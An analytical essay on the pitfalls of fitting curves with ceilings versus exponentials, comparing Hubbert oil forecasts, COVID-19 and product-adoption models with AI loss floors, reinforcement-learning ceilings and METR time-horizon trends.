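Past output was little help in choosing a ceiling. *Hubbert's model*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports fits with ceilings from 150 to 600 billion barrels. Their r² values ran only from 0.9991 down to 0.9946, and the article concludes that goodness of fit gives no reason to prefer any of them. That slightly understates the difference, because the unexplained variance is six times as large at 600 billion as at 150 billion. An analyst who believed the errors were independent would have been confident in the lowest ceiling, but the country passed it long ago, and cumulative output had reached 239 billion barrels by 2021.

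For several decades Hubbert nevertheless looked right. US output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 and fell to 1.8 billion in 2008. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing opened up shale, and output passed the old peak in 2018. By Deming's reckoning, the 4.5 billion barrels produced in 2019 were more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve predicted for that year. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts output at a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, about 5 billion for the year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026.

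Deming treats this as a refutation and considers the method unsound from the start, because Hubbert had written that a production curve could have several peaks. His history is openly hostile, and it leaves out how well the obvious alternative, extending the earlier growth trend, would have done. From 1880 to 1930, US output doubled every 8.7 years, passing 100 million barrels in 1903. Extending that trend gives about 6.3 billion barrels for 1955, 2.6 times the real figure; about 21 billion for 1970, six times the real figure; and roughly 1,000 billion for 2019. Hubbert's curve was a far better guide for planning the half-century after 1956, even though its ceiling was wrong.

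Hubbert also reported that every production series he plotted, covering coal, oil and gas in the United States, Texas and the world, grew exponentially at first and then fell below the exponential. US coal did so around 1910, after doubling every 10.5 years for six decades. Extrapolating the early growth would have overshot in these cases, which get less attention than the failed predictions of a peak.

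His two local examples show where the ceilings went wrong. Illinois had one burst of discoveries from about 1905, when geologists relied on surface rocks, and a second after 1937, when they began to use the seismograph. Deming puts the second peak at about four times the height of the first. A ceiling fitted to the first burst would have been a fair estimate of what surface geology could find. In 2019 Ohio's output also passed its peak from around 1896, although Ohio was supposed to be the simple case of one peak and a slow decline.

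Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT'S UNRELIABILITY-1* later applied Hubbert's method to two large US oil regions, the San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin, and found that it again underestimated the oil eventually recovered. Early estimates of a field's size usually grow as companies learn more about it. Hubbert had already seen this happen in the Middle East, where new discoveries had made him raise his estimate from the 155 billion barrels he started from to 375 billion by 1956.

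Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels and forecast a peak around 2000. Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* notes that by 2014 world output had exceeded his forecast, at over 30 billion barrels a year. In 1998 Campbell and Laherrère predicted a peak shortly after 2000 followed by irreversible decline, but output reached 34 billion barrels in 2018. Sandberg and colleagues collected many such forecasts, not all of them made by fitting a sigmoid directly, and describe a steady stream of predictions that the peak was imminent while production kept rising.

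### Epidemics that ended and one that came back

Epidemic forecasts can be checked sooner. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted COVID-19 would peak in late October of that year, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. When they wrote, in September 2021, the count was already at least ten times as high. They also describe a data scientist who fitted a sigmoid to US cases in April 2020. The fit was excellent at first, but the cases later diverged from the curve.

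Sigmoid curves fit outbreaks in China well, but analysts fitted them after the outbreaks had run their course, so the good fits are little evidence that anyone could have forecast the outbreaks. Epidemiologists whom Sandberg and colleagues cite found that such fits become reliable only once the daily increase in cases has peaked.

A pure exponential would have done much worse on the same outbreaks. If cases double every three days, the count starting from a single infection exceeds the world's population in about 100 days. This extrapolation fails for every epidemic that ends, and epidemiologists know in advance that it will because the number of people to infect is finite.

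Knowing that did not make the COVID-19 forecasts accurate, because the first slowdowns came from lockdowns and caution, which reduced contacts long before the virus ran out of people to infect. When contacts resumed, so did growth. Sandberg and colleagues partly blame governance failures and second and third waves that the models left out. Fitting a logistic curve assumes that whatever is slowing growth is permanent, but in 2020 a government could remove the limit within weeks, as shale drillers had removed another over the previous decade.

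### Estimated markets that grow with the data

Marketing researchers have studied the bias in fitted ceilings more systematically. The standard tool is the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. If N people have adopted it so far and m eventually will, new adoptions arrive at the rate

dN/dt = (p + q·N/m)·(m − N).

The coefficient p represents buying independently of others, and q represents imitation of earlier buyers. When p = 0, the model becomes the logistic equation with growth rate q and ceiling m.

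In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. They then refitted the model to twelve innovations, using progressively longer spans of data. On average, each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated market by about 5%. If that relationship held while adoption doubled, the estimated market would grow by about 40%, even if the product had not changed.

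Estimates from the Bass model can drift even when the model is correct and the ceiling is fixed. Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the model itself, so the market did not expand as real markets do when populations grow and prices fall. The estimates still drifted about as much as they had on real data. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fits underestimated the market by as much as 20% and overestimated imitation by 30%. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations, or the last observation was further from the ceiling. Making the model more flexible by adding parameters increased the drift for six innovations.

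This is the best evidence that fitted ceilings are biased towards the last data point, because it includes a case with a known ceiling as well as real products. But the bias is not universal. In *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) fitted a model that includes the Bass model as a special case to simulated data and twelve real adoption records. When adoption had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling fell as more data arrived.

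A bias that causes a 20% underestimate would ruin a production plan, but it cannot account for a COVID-19 forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten or for oil output six times the predicted level. Those errors arose because a new wave of infections and a new way of drilling changed the process, so better statistics would have reduced them only a little.

### Solar power, birth rates and air speed

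Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that people expect trends to level off too soon, and it collects more records of this. In the best known, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected each year that solar installations would level off or even fall, and each year they kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations made the corresponding mistake with falling birth rates. It projected in country after country that the decline would slow, but the decline continued. The essay says that South Korea's birth rate may finally have flattened, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

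The energy agency works from scenarios with assumptions about government policy, and the UN's method draws on the experience of other countries, so neither set of projections came from fitting a saturating curve to the series alone. Their errors are evidence about expert judgement, and perhaps about institutional caution, more than about whether μ can be estimated. The annual projections of each trend also share similar assumptions, so ten wrong projections are closer to one independent error than to ten.

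The air speed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Anyone who had extrapolated the rise would have overshot. Within each generation, progress slowed as the engine neared its limits, so a forecaster who fitted a sigmoid each time would have predicted the final ceiling too early two or three times before being right once. Astral Codex Ten attributes the final halt partly to engineering and partly to money, since no country wanted to pay for the next kind of engine. An engineer could have calculated the engineering limit, but speed records contain no information about budgets.

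### Do the errors lean one way?

In most of the cases above with a published ceiling, the ceiling was too low or came too early. The way people find such cases would produce this pattern even if the errors were balanced, so the pattern alone does not give forecasters a reason to distrust ceilings in general.

While a series is still growing, the only forecasts that can be shown to be wrong are those that predicted a ceiling too early. A forecast of another century of growth may be just as wrong, but no one can show that yet. Once growth has ended, every unlimited extrapolation is wrong, and its error increases each year. A list made up of solar power and world oil will therefore make premature ceilings look like the usual mistake, while a list of finished epidemics and speed records will do the same for unlimited extrapolation.

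The verdict on a single forecast can reverse depending on when it is checked. In 2008, after 38 years of decline, US oil production was a famous success for the idea of a ceiling, but by 2018 it had become a famous failure. The verdict on Mathlib4 could also change if its reviewers became much faster or its contributors lost interest.

The well-known examples are also a biased sample, because accurate forecasts of a levelling market are routine and don't get written about. Astral Codex Ten presents its examples as a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", with first place going to a 2026 sigmoid fit to AI data, and such a list would not be expected to include sigmoids that worked. Absurd extrapolations are also missing from the record, because people who see that a forecast is absurd, such as 1,000 billion barrels a year, rarely publish it.

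The two kinds of error also differ in size, so simply counting them is misleading. A ceiling set too low gives an error no larger than the growth that follows, which was tenfold for COVID-19 by September 2021. The error from extrapolating an exponential past a real ceiling has no such limit, and for US oil it would have been a factor of more than 200 by 2019. Someone who counts failures may therefore prefer extrapolation, even though almost any ceiling gives a smaller average error.

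A fair test needs records chosen before anyone looks at how the forecasts turned out. *Testing Hubbert* (Brandt, 2006) has a suitable collection of 139 oil production curves, from single US states up to continents. It compares Hubbert's bell-shaped curve with five alternatives, fitting each to the available history, which tests the shape of production but not forecasts made along the way. To test forecasts directly, one could cut these records at successive dates, fit a form with a ceiling and one without at each cut, and score both at fixed distances ahead.

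## AI training curves and the loss floor

AI developers can check a forecast much sooner than oil forecasters can. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, then train a large model and see how close the curve came. They usually forecast the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better.

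When the resource is training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the loss law from the opening section becomes

L = E + A·C^(−α).

For ordinary text, the floor, now written E, must be above zero because the same words can continue in many ways and no model can always predict which one will follow. Nobody knows its exact value.

### A floor that looks like a smaller exponent

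Suppose E = 1, A = 9 and α = 0.3, and an analyst fits a pure power law to the noiseless losses at C = 1, 10 and 100.

| C | True loss | Power law fitted to the first three rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.88 |
| 10 | 5.51 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

The fitted exponent is 0.243 instead of 0.3. The fit is within 2.4% of all three points, but its forecast for the last row is about a third of the true curve's floor.

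The saturation ratio here is E/(L − E), so the knee is where the loss L is twice the floor E. The earlier results on slopes and on detecting a bend apply unchanged with this ratio.

### From no floor to a disputed one

The best-known early scaling law for language models, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had no floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, quote it in a form that goes to zero as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase. Later that year Henighan and colleagues included a constant when they extended the approach to images, video and mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also used one in 2022, in the work behind the Chinchilla model:

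L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and estimated the loss floor, E, at 1.6934. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They refitted the same formula and obtained E = 1.8172 with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval, roughly 1.76 to 1.88, excludes the original estimate.

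The data were much the same, so the difference came from the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before reaching the best fit. The same mistake made their confidence intervals far too narrow. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how to divide compute between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

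*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the original graph and got an interval about 0.045 wide, over forty times the reported width. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution already found, a method that mostly measures how far the fitting software moves before it stops.

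With 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, the two formulas give these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

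The formulas differ by about 1% or less over the first three rows, which span a ten-thousandfold range of compute. But reaching a loss of 1.90 takes 19 times as much compute under the re-fit as under the original, and a loss of 1.80 is possible only under the original.

If the re-fit is right, even the smallest model in the table is slightly past the knee, with a saturation ratio of 1.1, which helps explain how 240 points could determine E to within a few per cent. A pure power law would therefore be misleading here. The loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.18 in compute, but the slope of the total loss is only 0.067 between the first two rows and 0.019 between the third and fourth. A power law through the first two rows predicts a loss of 1.37 for the fourth, well below the floor.

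With an exponent of 0.18, compute must vary 360,000-fold for C^α to vary tenfold, and few developers have comparable runs that span that range.

### Near-ties that disagree about the future

Even a correctly fitted floor may be one of many that fit almost equally well. To find the others, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the space of possible parameter values into boxes and calculate a lower limit on the error within each box. They discard the boxes that cannot match the best fit found so far and split the rest into smaller ones. The remaining boxes contain every near-optimal fit, and the spread of their forecasts shows how uncertain the forecast is given the data.

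On synthetic data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum were extrapolated to 300 times the range of the training runs, and their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a 1% increase in squared error stays inside a 95% interval for any series with fewer than about 385 points. The sets of training runs used for these fits often have only a few dozen.

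On four sets of real training runs from published work, fits at least as good as the standard procedure's disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Better software would remove that part, but not the disagreement on the synthetic data, where both fits were already nearly optimal.

### Choosing a formula by its forecasts

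Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) that researchers should compare scaling formulas by how well they extrapolate, not by how closely they fit. The same year, Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws, which join several power laws smoothly and can also include a floor. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, use the version with one break, where t is the number of training steps:

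L = E + b·t^(−c₀)·(1 + (t/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

The excess loss falls with exponent c₀ before the break at step d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

Even a flexible formula cannot detect a break that lies beyond the data. Suppose the exponent halves from 0.2 to 0.1 at step d, with f = 0.2. The last factor in the formula raises the excess loss by 26% at ten times d and by 1.4% at d itself, but by only 0.008% at a third of d. An analyst whose data end at a third of d cannot estimate d or c₁. This is a milder form of the problem with Sandberg and colleagues' damping function, which has a sharp corner.

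Breaks like this occur in real training runs. Mircea and colleagues trained six language models with 14 to 472 million parameters and examined two larger ones, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. In all eight, the loss curve bent abruptly at a step between about 3,700 and 6,000, then followed a shallower straight line on log-log axes. For OLMo-7B, the loss was about 2.64 at the bend and 2.03 at the end of training. Anyone who mistook the bend for the approach to a floor would have estimated the floor much too high.

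They attribute the slowdown to conflicts between examples, where a change that improves the prediction of some tokens makes others worse. Larger models reached a lower loss before their curves bent and generally improved faster afterwards. The floor contributed little to the slowdown, since the second line alone, without a floor, typically matched the final loss to within 1%. However, the line was fitted to finished runs, not used to forecast them.

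Other learning curves can be even less regular. The Learning Curve Database records how the error of many machine-learning methods changes with more training examples. In its 2025 version, about one curve in seven departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns, roughly twice the earlier estimate. A formula that falls smoothly to a floor cannot describe a curve where error rises with more data.

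### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers often measure performance by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 1.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor (GPU) time to study how the pass rate grows with compute. They fitted this sigmoid:

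R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A now stands for the ceiling. The gain, R − R₀, is exactly the saturating power law, with k = B and the knee at C_mid.

They gave three reasons for the choice. Earlier work had found that sigmoids predict bounded measures such as accuracy well. A power law has no lower bound at small C, so an analyst has to discard more of the early data, and their longest run had only about 75 evaluation points to fit. The sigmoid also gave far more stable results. For that run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared fits to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours:

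| Formula | Data used, GPU-hours | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |
| Sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |

They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

Both formulas in this comparison have a ceiling. The power law is R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. It has the same form as the loss law, except that it rises to a ceiling instead of falling to a floor. The sigmoid approaches this power law when C is far above C_mid. The result therefore shows that two curves with the same final approach can give very different ceilings because they treat the early data differently. Since both formulas have a ceiling, it does not show that a forecaster should prefer a formula with a ceiling to one without.

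Even the sigmoid fits omit roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly. That is 3% of the data for the longest fit, but 19% for the many shorter runs, where a fit to the first 8,000 hours was used to forecast the next 8,000. Those forecasts were also close, as was one for a much larger model, from 16,000 hours to 45,000. The estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way across three independent runs of the same recipe, and the margin of error was set at 0.02.

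This works much better than in pretraining mostly because B is large. B was about 2 for the recommended recipe, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies C^B by about 100. With the pretraining exponent of 0.18, the same increase multiplies C^α by only 1.5. A reinforcement-learning run therefore passes its knee within a practical compute budget, and a run that has just reached half of its possible gain will reach 80% of it when its compute doubles.

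The tests cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, and only recipes that stayed stable. One baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve cannot predict. The search also covered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so a sigmoid fit could not have returned the power law's ceiling of 1.0. The estimate of 0.645 is far enough from both limits that they probably didn't affect it.

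The ceiling also applies only to the training recipe used to estimate it. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers raised it too. The original 0.52 was not a limit on what the model could learn, because rounding error had lowered it.

A successor, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), derived two approximate laws from a simplified model of reinforcement learning: a sigmoid, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The straight line fitted the paper's training runs as well as the sigmoid did, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau shows only late in training. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but those in other domains were less consistently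 reliable.

Such a tie is expected near the middle of the curve, because a sigmoid plotted against log compute stays within two percentage points of a straight line between 27% and 73% of the possible gain. The good forecasts of 2025 therefore depended on runs long enough to show the plateau.

### OpenAI's loss record

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of curve, which plots successive models by date. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining each model, OpenAI tested it on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

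*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Two joined lines have four constants, which is a lot to estimate from at most 13 points, but the change in slope is so large that the exact date matters little.

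The first line smooths over an uneven history. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and later models went below 0.8. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An analyst with these figures at the end of 2025 could easily have fitted a floor near 0.9. Only GPT-4.5, an unusually large model at about 0.876, would have stood out. Within a year, newer models had gone well below that floor.

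The loss law L = E + A·C^(−α) holds for one method and one mix of training data, with only compute changing. Applying it to a series of releases would be a mistake, because a developer may change the method, the data and the compute from one release to the next. Better methods lower A, better data can change A and α, and C depends on budgets and on when the company chooses to attempt a large run. Loss can stall for two years because nobody trained a bigger model, or drop sharply because several improvements arrived together, and neither event is evidence about the floor, E.

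The acceleration is no better as evidence that the floor is far away. If E were 0, the two slopes would mean that the excess loss was shrinking by 2.4% a year at a loss of 0.9 and by 20% a year at 0.8. If E were 0.6, the rates would be 7% and 78%. Progress would have accelerated sharply in both cases, and the record gives no reason to prefer either value. It shows only that the floor for this test must lie below the lowest loss yet measured. The new trend also can't last, because a fall of 0.156 a year from a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years.

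### Objections to the 2026 bend

Some critics doubt that the bend reflects faster research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and released the accumulated progress at once. The timing supports this, because the bend coincides with a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

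Averaged over the whole record, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, more than twice METR's earlier slope and about a third of the recent one. If the delay explains the bend, the rate should drop back towards that average once OpenAI has caught up, but it should stay high for longer if research has sped up. The few months of data since February 2026 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

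Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is averaged per token, so if a new tokeniser divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss rises by about 0.05, even if the model predicts the code equally well. That would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Such a change, if uncorrected, could make the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, but it could not explain a bend in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

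The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores together and preserve much of the trend. A change in the training mix is harder to rule out, because a developer that adds more code can lower the loss on code without making the model better at predicting text in general. The loss floor for code may also differ from the floor for other data.

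### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss record. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling law without a floor. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the record runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a much lower loss.

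The two companies' numbers are on different scales because each tests its models on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that only the slopes are comparable. A floor estimated from one company's record therefore would not apply to the other's. Dates are also a poor proxy for compute. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train.

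Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 127 and 149. Ability kept rising while the loss appeared to have reached its floor.

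The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices stayed on theirs. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports.

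Raschka reads OpenAI's record as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. A plot against dates combines the effects of several changes, and plotting against compute would account for one of them. Estimating the loss floor E would still require a set of runs that use the same method, data, tokeniser and test, and differ only in compute. Those runs would have to extend far enough for the excess loss to bend away from a straight line.

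## AI capability measured over time

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but not what work it can do. METR's time horizon measures ability by how long tasks take people and, unlike a test score, has no built-in maximum. Since March 2025, METR has plotted leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the points have stayed close to a straight line. Critics have fitted a sigmoid to the same points and placed its inflection point in the past.

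### From task results to a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

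Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t.

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t. The constant α is higher for a more able model, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which p is one half. At that length, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ h = α/β.

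For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. This logistic curve relates success to task length, so it does not show whether ability will level off over time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was originally estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

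To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date d:

log h = c + r·d, which is the same as h = e^c·e^(r·d).

The horizon grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates do not use release dates. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, and they do not dispute it.

### The trend and its revisions

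METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
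| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row changes so little partly because version 1.1 reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models. The other rows show that the choice of tasks affects the trend. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

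The individual measurements are much less certain than they look on the smooth plot. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the rest come from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
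| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

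METR published its newest measurements, which use a suite with longer tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

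Errors in human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope or bend the line. Such an error remains possible because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

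### A sigmoid through fifteen models

In a preprint of February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) asked *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and argued that the data did not support it. They took METR's original estimates for 15 models that had set a record on release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve with three parameters:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

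The sigmoid's ceiling is γ, and the other two parameters set the speed and the date of the turning point. The best fit put that date at 6 June 2025. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had dismissed a sigmoid because its own fit put the turning point far in the future. They also reported a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential.

Most of the sigmoid's seemingly decisive win comes from the choice of units. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising the error in h, measured in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential by minimising the error in log h. The comparison used the error in minutes for both curves, so only the sigmoid was scored on the error it had been fitted to minimise.

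In minutes, the newest models count for almost everything. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds about a thousand times as much squared error as a 20% miss on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. Refitting both curves to METR's original estimates gives roughly these values, in minutes:

| Model | METR's estimate | Exponential, fitted to logarithms | Sigmoid, fitted to minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
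| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | below 0.00001 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| o3 | 94 | 62 | 85 |
| Grok 4 | 109 | 82 | 120 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 91 | 131 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 131 | 167 |

The sigmoid puts GPT-4's horizon at less than a tenth of METR's estimate and GPT-2's at under a thousandth of a second. Both errors are very large as ratios, but GPT-4's adds less than 2 to the mean squared error and GPT-2's adds almost nothing.

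The last four rows account for more than 90% of the exponential's squared error, and the exponential is too low in all four. It fit worse because recent models were better than the long-run trend predicted, so its high squared error is not evidence that growth was slowing. On a logarithmic plot, the same data curve upwards, which is why METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later.

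Fitting on a logarithmic scale also has a weakness. GPT-2 strongly affects the slope because it is so much older than the other models, although it could do only tasks lasting a few seconds. A forecaster interested in the next two years might reasonably give it less weight, but a fit in minutes discards nearly all the data from before 2024.

The apparent slowdown also depends on very few models. The horizon rose by 84% in the 217 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a doubling time of 247 days. If the comparison ends instead with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days later and which METR originally estimated at 289 minutes, the doubling time drops to about 137 days.

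### What the next models did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's estimates on either side of the turning point were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted must be a little over 200 minutes. The refit above gives about 210 minutes.

METR had added Opus 4.5 to its page in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, so one published estimate was already above the plateau. But its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which did not exclude a ceiling of 210. Including this estimate without refitting the curves would raise the sigmoid's mean squared error from 27 to about 900 and the exponential's from 340 to about 1,800. Mean squared error is a poor basis for choosing between the two curves because one new model can multiply it by about thirty.

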